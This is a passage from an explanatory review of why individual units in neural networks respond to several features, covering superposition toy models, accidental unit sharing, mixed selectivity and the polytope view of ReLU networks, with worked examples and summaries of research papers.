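Compressed sensing, the mathematical study of recovering sparse signals from a small number of measurements, gives a stricter limit. Elhage and colleagues applied its results to the toy model and concluded that, at a fixed level of sparsity, the number of features can grow only in proportion to m. The limit on features per dimension is proportional to 1/(p ln(1/p)), where p is the fraction of inputs on which each feature is present. Ignoring the unknown constant, this is about 22 when p is 1% and about 145 when p is 0.1%. Sparsity therefore matters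 more than the exponential count of directions suggests.

### From directions to units

The basic model applies no nonlinear function to its hidden numbers, so one can rotate their axes without changing any output, as with the residual stream. We therefore can't use the model to learn whether individual units will have one role or several.

Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer, so that h = ReLU(Wx). They used five hidden units and ten features of decreasing importance. For each setting they displayed, they trained 1,000 networks and kept the one with the lowest loss.

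| How often each feature is present | Arrangement in the best network |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | Each unit represents one feature |
| 20–50% | Three units represent one feature each; two units share three features |
| 15% | Two units represent one feature each; three units share five features |
| 12% | One unit represents one feature; four units share six features |
| 5–8% | Five units share eight features |
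| 4% or less | Each of the ten features has its own pair of units |

In the second row, the two shared units use a binary code for three features, as h₁ and h₂ do in the earlier three-input example. In the last row, the five units form exactly ten pairs, so each unit helps to represent four features. A single network can therefore contain both monosemantic and polysemantic units, and the proportion of each changes as features become rarer.

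However, this model did not need its hidden ReLU, which only restricted how it could store features. When the units had a bias, training made all the biases positive and the units behaved linearly. The next experiment required a nonlinear function because the network had to compute the absolute value of each feature, with strengths now ranging from −1 to 1. Without sharing, this takes two units per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

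With 100 features and 40 units, every unit was used for a single feature when each feature was present at least 30% of the time. At 10%, a few units were slightly polysemantic. At 3%, a few were highly polysemantic and were used for the less important features, and at 0.1% every unit was highly polysemantic. Between these extremes, many units had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. The strongest activations of such a unit would nearly all come from its main feature, and its weaker ones from a mixture of features.

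In these networks, the effect of one unit can depend on another. Suppose a unit has input weights of 2 for feature A and −½ for feature B, and output weights of ½ for A and 2 for B. When A is 1, the unit's activation is 2, which adds the correct 1 to the output for A but a false 4 to the output for B. When B is −1, the activation is 0.5, which adds the correct 1 to the output for B and only 0.25 to the output for A. When A would cause the false signal, a second unit pushes the output for B below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to zero. The first unit can therefore contribute to the output for B when A is absent without distorting it when A is present.

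### How training divides the available room

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, give an account of which features share dimensions and which do not. They call the fraction Dᵢ a feature's capacity. It lies between 0 and 1, and the capacities of all features together cannot exceed the number of dimensions. At the lowest achievable loss, a little extra capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount whichever sharing feature received it. Otherwise, moving capacity from one sharing feature to another would lower the loss further. A feature gets a full dimension if, even when it has almost all of one, extra capacity would reduce the loss more for it than for the sharing features. It gets none if even its first bit of capacity would reduce the loss less than giving that capacity to the sharing features.

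Their model computes something instead of storing and recovering its input. Its task is to output the sum of vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, using units that square their inputs. When one unit handles two features, squaring their sum also produces a product of the two that isn't part of the correct answer. Averaged over inputs, the loss is

(k − 1) Σᵢ(‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

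where the second sum covers all pairs of different features. The first term measures how poorly the model captures the true effects and the second measures the false products. The number k is the kurtosis of the features, which is high when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally large. A higher k gives the first term more weight, so the model gains more from covering additional features and loses relatively less from interference.

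Features share dimensions only if k is above 3. For a feature that is present with probability p, and then takes any value between −1 and 1 with equal probability, k is 1.8/p, so sharing is possible only if p is below 60%. This is close to the 57% found above for a different task, nonlinear function and network.

As an example, take two dimensions and five features that are each present 10% of the time, so k is 18. The formula in the paper gives these capacities:

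| Importance | Capacity |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0 |

The first feature has one dimension to itself, the next three share the other, and the model doesn't represent the last. A network with fewer dimensions than features can therefore still keep some features separate, so finding a few units that each represent a single feature doesn't rule out superposition elsewhere in the same layer.

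### Evidence from larger networks

Elhage and colleagues pointed to several observations in real networks that fit the effect of sparsity they predicted. In the image model InceptionV1, the proportion of polysemantic units increases with depth. Later layers detect more specific things, such as floppy ears instead of edges, and these occur less often. Units in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic. If that layer separates the meanings of a word such as "die" in English, German, Dutch and Afrikaans, its features would be very rare. These are explanations after the fact.

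Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) tested this view more quantitatively in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, which examines how language models improve with size. They trained a version of the toy model in which some features were more frequent than others, and varied the amount of superposition by adjusting weight decay, a training setting that shrinks weights. With little superposition, the loss came mainly from dropped features, so how it fell with the number of dimensions m depended on how common those features were. With strong superposition, the model represented every feature and the loss came from interference. Squared overlaps between directions shrink as 1/m, and the loss fell at about this rate across a wide range of feature frequencies.

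They then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from its row in the matrix that produces the final token scores. A vocabulary can contain more than 50,000 tokens, while the vectors have at most a few thousand dimensions. The average squared overlap between rows shrank roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, or width. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m^0.91 (± 0.04 in the exponent), so doubling the width reduced it by about 47%. Published results for another family, Chinchilla, implied an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

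The overlaps alone are weak evidence, because some overlap is unavoidable when there are more tokens than dimensions, and random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. The match between the overlaps and the loss is more informative, but wider models usually have more layers too, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how depth affects the loss. Their evidence is also about token directions at the model's output, so it doesn't show why a particular unit in an MLP layer has several roles.

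Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to measure superposition without knowing the features in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder to split a layer's activations into candidate features, and calculated each one's share, pᵢ, of the total activation. The effective number of features is then

F = e^H, where H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Two features with equal shares count as two, while two with shares of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4. Dividing the effective number of features, F, by the number of units, N, gives the amount of superposition. A value above 1 means the layer represents more effective features than it could keep separate.

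In 100 toy models that compressed 20 features into five units, this measure correlated at 0.94 with reference values taken directly from the weights. When the researchers applied it to small transformers that reverse or sort a sequence, they found that these needed about 12 and 10 effective features, respectively. As they reduced the number of dimensions, F/N rose towards 1 and then stopped, and further compression damaged performance. They think this is probably because these tasks use the same features on almost every input, so sharing would cause constant interference. The result supports the claim that a shortage of room produces superposition only if features are also sparse.

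For an MLP layer in the small language model Pythia-70M, the paper gives about 5,600 effective features in one passage and 10,000 in another. The second figure is 20 times the paper's count of neurons. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare networks under identical settings, not as a literal count.

Training a network to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause errors, does not always reduce superposition, although the hypothesis predicts that it should. The prediction follows from the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, in which superposition made networks more than three times as vulnerable to such inputs. Bereska and colleagues found that the effect of the training depended on the task and the size of the network. In image classifiers with two classes, it increased the effective number of features by up to 100%, but with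 ten classes it reduced the number by up to 60%. Larger networks were more likely to gain features. Interference may still contribute to adversarial vulnerability.

Superposition could also hide similarities between networks, because two networks might represent the same features but distribute them differently over their units. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2026) replaced units with the features found by sparse autoencoders and measured how well one network's activations predicted another's. The match typically improved in toy models, with similar improvements between image networks and between image networks and brains.

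Researchers differ on how settled the hypothesis is. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues consider the evidence for superposition ample in their synthesis, *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Nature Machine Intelligence, 2026). They connect three bodies of work: identifiability theory, which gives conditions under which a trained classifier recovers the underlying features up to a linear mixture; compressed sensing, which gives conditions for separating that mixture; and behavioural tests of whether people can understand the results. Ashour, in *The Inevitable Catastrophe of Neuronal Polysemanticity*, more cautiously describes superposition as a hypothesised cause of polysemantic units.

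### Features chosen by the experimenter

The main objection to the toy models is that their features are known in advance, independent and sparse. Features in a real network may have none of these properties.

The assumption that features occur independently is the easiest to relax, and relaxing it changes the results. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave a model ten dimensions and two groups of ten features that always appeared together within their group. The model made the directions within each group nearly perpendicular, so interference occurred mainly between groups. Inputs from just one group would show little sign of superposition. In another experiment, when pairs of linked features were present often enough, the model merged each pair into a single direction representing their combination, so it represented one feature where the experimenter would count two.

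Many features of language are plausibly sparse. Elhage and colleagues note that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, who probably appear less than once in a million tokens. But a network does not necessarily need a separate feature for each rare thing it represents. In the earlier example of red and blue shapes, two units represented four objects by encoding colour and shape separately. A network might similarly represent an obscure chemist through a combination of profession, country and period, without giving that person a separate direction. Counting the things a network represents may therefore overstate its shortage of units.

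The hardest problem is that no one has a list of the features in a real network. Elhage and colleagues use a working definition of a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own unit. They admit that the definition is slightly circular. It also makes superposition in smaller networks almost inevitable, since any small network that represents enough of a larger network's features will have more features than units.

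Measuring features with a sparse autoencoder doesn't fully solve this. Bereska and colleagues note that a larger autoencoder can split one feature into several, and that some concepts seem to form circles instead of single directions. Both problems affect the feature count being compared with the number of units.

Mixed units alone do not show that a network has too few units for its features. Dropout, a training method that randomly switches units off, had been found in earlier work to make units more polysemantic, because features have to spread over several units to survive. But Bereska and colleagues found that it reduced the effective number of features in their small networks by up to half.

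## The view that units mix features even when there is no shortage

The results with dropout suggest that a shortage of units is not the only reason units mix features. Scherlis and colleagues, who attribute mixing to limited capacity, also acknowledge other causes.

Researchers have proposed three reasons why a unit might mix features even in a layer with more units than features. The features may lie at an angle to the units' axes, two features may end up on the same unit by accident during training, or the network's computations may require mixed units. Each of these could also happen alongside superposition.

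### Features at an angle to the units

Suppose that two units represent two features, f₁ and f₂, like this:

u₁ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2

u₂ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2

Both units respond to both features, so an observer who looked at either unit alone would call it polysemantic. But the layer has lost nothing, because a later layer can recover each feature exactly:

f₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2

f₂ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2

The two features have directions (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707). Their overlap is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so they don't interfere. The features are as separate as they would be with one unit each, but their directions lie at 45 degrees to the units' axes.

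For this reason, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by the directions of features instead of the behaviour of units. Features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder of a specified kind can still recover each one accurately enough. By this definition, the two units above are polysemantic, but their features are not in superposition.

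When two features lie at an angle, a linear readout recovers both perfectly. When they share one dimension, the best linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, according to Shi and colleagues, while a readout with a ReLU can recover almost all of it if the features are rare enough.

### Why some layers have preferred axes

The nonlinear function in an MLP layer gives features a reason to line up with units. Suppose the strengths of f₁ and f₂ lie between 0 and 1. If each feature has its own unit, ReLU leaves both numbers unchanged. If the features are at 45 degrees, it can merge different inputs:

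| f₁ | f₂ | u₁, u₂ before ReLU | u₁, u₂ after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.707, 0.707 | 0.707, 0.707 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.707, −0.707 | 0.707, 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.707, 0 | 0.707, 0 |

After ReLU, later layers cannot distinguish the second input from the third. Whenever f₂ is at least as strong as f₁, the sum for u₂ is zero or negative, so ReLU sets u₂ to zero and later layers receive only the total f₁ + f₂.

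A network could avoid this by adding a bias of 0.707 to u₂. The sum would then never be negative, so ReLU would have no effect. But the layer would no longer do anything nonlinear, and nonlinearity is usually its purpose.

The pressure for features to align with the units is also weak when the features are rare. The merger in the table causes errors only when both features are present. If each is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both are present on only one input in 10,000. Aligning the features with the units would therefore reduce errors only slightly, and random fluctuations in training could outweigh that benefit.

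The residual stream has no such pressure. Suppose a component reads the stream r by multiplying it by a matrix W. One can replace r with Rr, where R is a rotation, and W with WRᵀ. The component still receives the same numbers, because

WRᵀRr = Wr

If one rotates every vector that the components add to the residual stream, and rotates the weights that read from the stream to match, the network's outputs stay the same. (This ignores normalisation steps, which can depend slightly on the axes.) We should therefore expect individual numbers in the residual stream to mix features by default, whereas mixing in an MLP unit needs more explanation.

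### A face-recognition network

Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, found mixing of this kind in a network that turns a photograph of a face into 512 activations. They used about 22,000 photographs of 3,531 people to test how much information each unit carried about the person's identity, the person's gender and the camera angle.

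To find out how widely the network spread this information, they tested identification using only random subsets of units, with 50 subsets of each size. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that two photographs of the same person match more closely than two photographs of different people. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Measure | Identity | Gender | Viewpoint |
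|---|---|---|---|
| Result with all 512 units | AUC about 1.0 | 91.1% correct | Error of 7.35 degrees |
| Effect of removing units | AUC of 0.95 with 16 units, 0.80 with 4 and 0.72 with 2 | Gradual decline | Chance level with 32 units |
| Average share of a unit's variance explained | 69.1% | 0.45% | 0.20% |
| Units with a statistically detectable effect | 100% | 71.5% | 54.7% |

Almost any small group of units was enough to identify people fairly well. 95% of the correlations between pairs of units were below 0.17 in size, so this was not because the units were copies of one another. Estimating viewpoint accurately required nearly half of the units, because each provided only a faint signal.

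Parde and colleagues then used principal component analysis to describe the same activations on a different set of perpendicular axes, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Information about identity was mainly in the first 150 components, gender in roughly the next 50, and viewpoint in those after 200. The separation was approximate, as a few of the first ten components also carried information about gender. But the axis of each of the 512 units was about equally similar to all the components, so no unit was aligned mainly with those for one property.

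The layer had 512 units, so a shortage of units does not explain why the network spread just two properties, gender and viewpoint, over hundreds of them. The layer may still have been short of units for other features, since the network had learned to distinguish 58,020 people. The effects of gender and viewpoint on single units were also tiny, and would be too weak to make a unit polysemantic under the strict definition that Barez and colleagues use.

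Because these effects are small, someone who recorded one unit's activations would conclude that it distinguished people and was unaffected by viewpoint, and would miss its contribution to the network's estimate of the camera angle.

Parde and colleagues conclude that any set of perpendicular axes would have served this network equally well, so training was very unlikely to produce axes with a simple meaning. This argument is more plausible for the final description of a face, which is compared as a whole with other descriptions, than for a hidden layer, where a ReLU is applied to each unit separately.

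### Features that share a unit by accident

Training that pushes each feature onto a single unit can still push two features onto the same unit. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity, because the network could have done its task without sharing units.

A preliminary report on the same work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism with a small model. It has n features and m units, with m at least as large as n. Each feature i has a list of m weights, Wᵢ, which connect it to the units. As in the toy model of superposition, the network encodes its input with these weights and uses them again to recover it. The loss for feature i is

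(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² + λ Σₖ |Wᵢₖ|

where the first sum covers all the other features and the second covers all the units. The first term rewards the network for recovering the feature at full strength, and the next penalises interference. The last is L1 regularisation, a penalty of strength λ on the size of the activations, which favours using few units.

Training starts from random weights, so each feature has some connection to every unit. If we leave interference aside, a weight of size w changes at a rate proportional to

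(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)w − λ

The upward push is proportional to the weight, while the downward push is the same for all weights. Suppose ‖Wᵢ‖² is 0.9 and λ is 0.01. A weight of 0.15 then grows at a rate of 0.005, while a weight of 0.05 shrinks at the same rate. The threshold between growing and shrinking is λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²), here 0.1, and it rises as training continues. More and more weights fall below it until one is left, so the unit that happened to start with the largest weight usually ends up representing the feature.

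Two features collide if the same unit has the largest starting weight for both. With n features and m units, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and any given pair collides with probability 1/m. The number of pairs grows so quickly with n that collisions are common even when there are plenty of units, just as a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two who share a birthday.

What happens next depends on the signs of the two weights. If they are the same, the features interfere, and one or both lose their place on the unit. If they are opposite, one feature makes the activation positive and the other makes it negative, as in the opposite pairs of the toy model of superposition, so nothing pushes the features apart. Half of all collisions are of this kind, so the expected number of polysemantic units is about

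n²/4m

The researchers trained the model with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 units. The number of polysemantic units followed the formula, including the factor of one quarter, fairly closely. For 256 features, the formula gives:

| Units | Expected polysemantic units | Features that share a unit |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 50% |
| 1,024 | 16 | 13% |
| 4,096 | 4 | 3% |
| 16,384 | 1 | 1% |

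Sharing a unit becomes rare only when the number of units approaches the square of the number of features. Rotating the axes would not separate two features that share a unit, since both lie along one line. These pairs form even though the layer has unused units, unlike the pairs in the toy model of superposition.

Such accidents are unusually likely in this model because it was trained on one feature at a time, so two features that shared a unit never appeared in the same input. A reader of *Incidental polysemanticity* predicted that sharing would drop sharply, perhaps to zero, if features occurred together often enough. One of the researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together, but agreed that someone should test the prediction.

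The model's hidden units can also have negative activations, unlike ordinary ReLU units but like the gated units in many recent language models. L1 regularisation is uncommon in practice, but Lecomte and colleagues report that noise in the units' activity can also produce incidental polysemanticity, so the effect does not depend on that penalty.

If mixing is often accidental, changing how a network learns might reduce it without making the network larger. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests copying a shared unit, halving the output weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their input weights and training a bit longer. The copies might then diverge, each coming to represent one of the features. This is still only a proposal, and no one knows how much of the mixing in real networks began by accident.

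### Units that have to mix

A network may also mix features because its task depends on combinations of them. Suppose a layer has one unit for a and one for b, each either 0 or 1, and the next layer has to work out whether exactly one of them is active. A linear readout has the form

y = w₁a + w₂b + c

and no choice of weights works. The readouts for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, and so do the readouts for (1, 0) and (0, 1). But the correct answers add up to 0 in the first case and 2 in the second. A cut-off doesn't help, because the readout cannot be above the cut-off for both inputs in one pair and below it for both inputs in the other if the two pairs have the same total.

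One more unit, h = ReLU(a + b − 1), solves the problem. The answer is then a + b − 2h.

| a | b | h | a + b − 2h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The network doesn't even need the separate units for a and b. A unit computing ReLU(a + b) can replace them, which gives the answer

ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1)

This layer has two units for two features, so there is no shortage, but both of its units respond to both features.

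Multiplication can also lead units to mix features. A network can't compute xy by adding the outputs of units that each receive only x or only y. But xy equals ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, and units that receive x + y or x − y can approximate the two squares. If an observer varied x and y separately, each of these units would respond to both. But one could argue that x + y and x − y are the network's actual features, in which case the units aren't mixed.

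Neuroscientists call this kind of response mixed selectivity. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats the term as the usual name in neuroscience for polysemanticity. *Why neurons mix* (Fusi, Miller and Rigotti, 2016) uses it more narrowly, for a neuron whose response to combinations of task variables can't be predicted from its response to each variable alone. The unit h is an example, because it is inactive for a or b alone but active for both together.

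Their review distinguishes this from linear mixing, as in the 45-degree example, which adds no dimension to what a layer represents. In the example with a and b, a third unit that computes a + b would not help the readout, because the four possible inputs would still lie on a plane and no flat boundary could separate the two pairs. The nonlinear unit h lifts (1, 1) off that plane, which lets a linear readout divide the four inputs in all 16 possible ways instead of only 14.

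The advantage grows with the number of values each variable can take. Two variables with ten values each have 100 combinations. Neurons that each respond to only one of the variables can produce at most 19 dimensions of activity, while neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity can produce up to 100. Neurons in the brain can apparently acquire such responses easily, since Fusi and colleagues note that even a layer of nonlinear units with random weights creates them.

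The review also describes an experiment, published by Rigotti and colleagues in 2013, in which monkeys performed a memory task. Activity in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and decisions, had the maximum number of dimensions that the task allowed. This number fell when the animals made mistakes. The researchers could still tell accurately from the neurons' activity which two pictures the animal had seen, so the monkeys had probably not forgotten them. But the nonlinear mixed part of the neurons' responses had changed. This suggests that the animals used the mixtures to choose their answers, although the evidence is a correlation.

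Mixing also has drawbacks. Representations with more dimensions can make it harder to learn a general rule from a few noisy examples, and Fusi and colleagues recommend specialised neurons for tasks that depend on one variable. Some units with mixed selectivity also have a simple description. The unit h detects "both a and b", which many people would count as one concept. Usefulness is thus a good explanation for units that combine properties relevant to the same decision, but a less obvious one for a unit that responds to cat faces on some inputs and car fronts on others, since few tasks depend on that combination.

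### What happens when the layer gets wider

The proposed causes imply different results if researchers add units to a layer while keeping its features and task the same.

| Cause of mixing | Effect of adding units | Another sign of this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Too few units | Mixing declines as the number of units approaches the number of features | Features have overlapping directions |
| Features at an angle to the units | Little change | Rotating the axes separates the features |
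| Accidents in training | Doubling the units halves the number of shared ones | Different random starts mix different features |
| Needs of the task | Some mixed units remain | Removing these units harms answers that depend on the combination |

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, came close to testing these predictions. They generated inputs with 512 features, of which eight were present on average, and compressed them into 64 numbers with a fixed random matrix. They then trained a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units to recover the features. For each unit, they divided its largest activation for any single feature by the sum of its activations for all features, and called the unit monosemantic if the result was above 0.999.

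With 1,024 hidden units, twice the number of features, networks trained at different learning rates had the same loss but very different numbers of monosemantic units. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step. At the highest rate, 503 features had one monosemantic unit each, five had two, and the other four had units that were nearly monosemantic. At low rates, many units responded to a large share of the features.

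These networks all had the same number of units, so that number can't explain why they differed. They differed because training took different paths, as one would expect if some mixing is accidental. Jermyn and colleagues could also make the networks highly monosemantic, at every learning rate they tried, by starting training with strongly negative biases, which keep units inactive unless their input is large.

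However, the birthday-style formula doesn't seem to describe this task. With 512 features and 1,024 units, it implies that about a quarter of the features share a unit, but almost none did in the network with the highest learning rate. Features regularly occurred together in this experiment, so the result fits the reader's prediction that co-occurrence would reduce sharing. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

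Widening the layer increased the number of monosemantic units. The proportion of units that were monosemantic peaked at one unit per feature and then fell, although Jermyn and colleagues suspect that the widest networks needed more training. They also compared networks that started with negative biases to more polysemantic ones that did not. The more monosemantic networks had a slightly lower loss with more than 512 units, but a slightly higher loss with 256 to 512. Jermyn and colleagues concluded, with little confidence, that mixing is how a network copes with having too few units. The experiment therefore supports the shortage explanation as well as the accidental one.

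Even the most monosemantic networks kept a group of highly polysemantic units. The group had 65 units when the input had 64 numbers, 33 when it had 32, and 130 when it had 128. Together these units computed an approximate linear copy of the input, which the network used to adjust the confidence of its feature detections. They responded to most features because this adjustment involved all the features, so they are an example of mixing that serves the task.

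All of these networks still had a shortage in their input. The hidden layer had enough units, but its input represented 512 features with only 64 numbers, so the features interfered with each other and the network had to separate them. Mixing increased smoothly as the researchers made features more common, and once an average input contained about 128 features, almost no monosemantic units were left. The hidden layer still had two units for every feature, so the mixing must have come from the interference in the input.

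## The view that a unit's role is set by the other active units

In the first two views, a unit plays several roles because its weights make it respond to several features. But a unit that responds to only one thing can still do different jobs, because later layers may use its activation differently depending on which other units are active. The clearest form of this third view relies on a mathematical property of ReLU networks.

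### Piecewise linearity

If we know which units are active on some input, we can replace every ReLU with a multiplication by 1 (active) or 0 (inactive), and the rest of the calculation is linear. For a network with one hidden layer, let D be a matrix with these ones and zeros on its diagonal. Then

y = W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂DW₁)x + (W₂Db₁ + b₂)

This has the form y = Ax + b. A and b are the same for all inputs that activate the same units, and they usually change when the set of active units changes. The same substitution works layer by layer in deeper networks, so a ReLU network of any depth is piecewise linear.

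A unit in the first layer is active when w · x + b is above zero, which holds for all inputs on one side of a flat boundary. A pattern of active and inactive units specifies one side of each unit's boundary, and its region is the set of inputs on all the specified sides. These regions are convex polytopes, which generalize polygons without dents to any number of dimensions. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that the regions of deep networks are convex polytopes too.

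To find a unit's effect on the output within a region, we follow every path from the unit to the output, multiply the weights along each path and add up the products. A path counts only if all the later units on it are active. Crossing a boundary changes which paths count, so the unit's effect can grow, disappear or change sign.

What activates a unit can also change. The activation of a unit deep in the network is a different linear function of the input in each region, so the unit may respond to different input properties even though its weights stay the same.

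### A unit that adds in one context and subtracts in another

Suppose that a unit has activation h, that c is a number representing the context, and that both feed into two later units:

g₁ = ReLU(h + c − 1)

g₂ = ReLU(h − c)

y = g₁ − g₂

| h | c | g₁ | g₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The unit adds 1 to y through g₁ when c is 1 and subtracts 1 through g₂ when c is 0. If both contexts were equally common, someone who measured only the unit's average effect would conclude that it had no effect.

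If h and c can take any value between 0 and 1, there are four regions:

| Active later units | y | Effect of a small increase in h |
|---|---|---|
| g₁ only | h + c − 1 | Raises y by the same amount |
| g₂ only | c − h | Lowers y by the same amount |
| Both | 2c − 1 | None |
| Neither | 0 | None |

The unit's measured effect therefore also depends on the size of the intervention. If h is 1 and c is 0.8, both later units are active, and a small change in h does not change y. But switching the unit off lowers y from 0.6 to 0, because h crosses two boundaries as it falls.

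When c is either 0 or 1, the rule y = (2c − 1)h covers both of this unit's effects on the output, with c setting the sign. One could argue that these opposite effects are two roles, but a contribution that changes with context may still have a short description. A unit is harder to describe if its effects differ across many contexts and no simple rule connects them.

### Regions as the basic object

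*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* proposes polytopes, instead of units or directions, as the basic objects for describing a network. One reason is that the meaning of a direction can depend on the length of the activation vector. When the researchers scaled up the activations that a photograph of a cougar produced in a hidden layer of InceptionV1, the network classified the photograph as a cheetah. Scaling did not change the direction of the activations, but the larger values switched later units on or off.

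A "spline code" identifies each polytope by recording, in ones and zeros, which units are active in a chosen series of layers. The codes of two neighbouring polytopes differ in only one unit, so the network usually transforms inputs in the two polytopes similarly. On this proposal, a feature is a group of nearby polytopes with similar transformations.

This suggests an explanation for polysemantic units and directions, such as a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to both dog noses and metal poles. According to the proposal, the unit's direction overlaps with several regions of activation space, each with a single meaning. As in the earlier examples, the other units' activations resolve the ambiguity, because they determine which region the input is in.

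The researchers tested this by grouping similar activations in InceptionV1 and GPT-2. Most of the groups had one recognisable meaning, such as a type of animal, strings of DNA letters or a particular emotional state. Grouping inputs by their spline codes also produced recognisable groups, although these codes leave out how strongly each unit is active. In an early layer of GPT-2, for example, one group contained "http" and "https".

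These results show that a network tends to represent similar inputs in similar ways, which most other views would also predict. The evidence would be stronger if the values along a single polysemantic direction fell into separate groups, each with its own meaning. A reader of the paper asked whether the researchers had tested this.

They did run a related test on a layer of GPT-2. They used a standard method to extract 64 directions from its activations, and found that most of these directions kept the same meaning across polytopes. The proposal allows for such directions, but they count against a stronger version of it, in which even the best directions would change meaning from one polytope to the next.

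Another test compared the number of polytope boundaries between pairs of images. If a network uses its nonlinear functions to separate categories, there should be more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The researchers counted the differences between two images' spline codes and divided by the distance between their activations. Images of different classes had more boundaries per unit of distance. The difference was small, but it grew towards the output and did not appear in an untrained network. This result is useful because every ReLU network has polytopes, even one with random weights, so their existence alone is not evidence that they carry meaning.

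The last prediction was that the classification would change where scaled activations crossed many boundaries. The researchers found a dense shell of boundaries when they scaled the activations down, but the classification often changed when they scaled them up, where boundaries were sparse. They consider the prediction only partly confirmed.

The proposal is compatible with superposition. If networks use ReLU to remove interference, boundaries should lie between overlapping features. The researchers argue that even a complete list of features would not be enough to predict a network's behaviour, because each combination of features interferes differently and can activate different later units. These differences matter less if interference is almost always too small to switch a unit on or off.

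The researchers are unsure whether polytopes are worth the extra complexity. Polytopes describe a ReLU network exactly, but they had not found a way to use them to break the network's activity into features that people could understand separately. For instance, a group of sunny photographs of ducks doesn't by itself show which part of the activity stands for "sunny" and which for "duck".

### The objection from layer normalisation

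The same reader raised another objection, about transformers. Before each layer of a transformer reads from the residual stream, a step called layer normalisation rescales the vector to a roughly fixed length. Rescaling preserves the vector's direction but could move it across a boundary into a different polytope, which would change the feature if features are polytopes. The amount of rescaling depends on everything in the stream, so it would be hard for the network to control. Training should therefore favour directions over polytopes as the carriers of meaning.

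Suppose a unit's sum is w · r + b, with w · r = 0.4 and b = −0.3. The sum is 0.1, so the unit is active. If we halve the length of r, the sum becomes −0.1 and the unit is inactive. If b were 0, changing the length of r could never change the sign of the sum.

The researchers agreed that normalisation could well favour directions, though they had not studied how strong the effect was. They replied that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes. If all the boundaries pass through the origin, as they do in a layer whose biases are zero, every polytope extends without limit and behaves much like a direction. They added that each layer is still nonlinear after normalisation, so an explanation probably still has to account for the nonlinear functions.

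The reader answered that the usual approach does not assume that networks are linear. Researchers using it look for meaningful directions before and after each nonlinear step, and treat the step as the mechanism to explain. So the dispute is mainly about whether regions are the best way to describe how context affects a unit's contribution.

### How many regions there are

A network with N ReLU units has at most 2^N patterns of active and inactive units, which is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for 100 units, but many of these are geometrically impossible. If a single layer of 100 units receives two numbers, each unit switches between active and inactive along one line in the input plane. 100 lines can divide a plane into at most 5,051 regions, and each region has one pattern.

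In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick extended this kind of limit to deep networks. The maximum number of patterns grows exponentially with depth, but they proved that the average number in networks with random starting weights is at most about N^d, where N is the number of units and d is the number of input values. For 100 units and two input values, that is about 10,000 patterns, regardless of the number of layers. In their experiments, the number of patterns stayed close to this bound during training, even on memorisation tasks designed to produce as many as possible.

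N^d is a much weaker limit when the input is large. With 784 pixels and 100 units, it is far greater than 2^100, so it doesn't limit the number of regions at all. In practice, the number of inputs also sets a limit, since a million images can occupy at most a million regions. But if nearly every image has its own region, listing the regions is no simpler than listing the images.

The number of linear regions also depends on how a region is defined. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) identifies six common definitions and finds that differences between them have led to inconsistencies in earlier work. For example, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) has one activation pattern for positive z and another for negative z, but it equals z in both cases. It therefore has two regions if we count activation patterns and one if we count formulas.

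### Explanations based on regions

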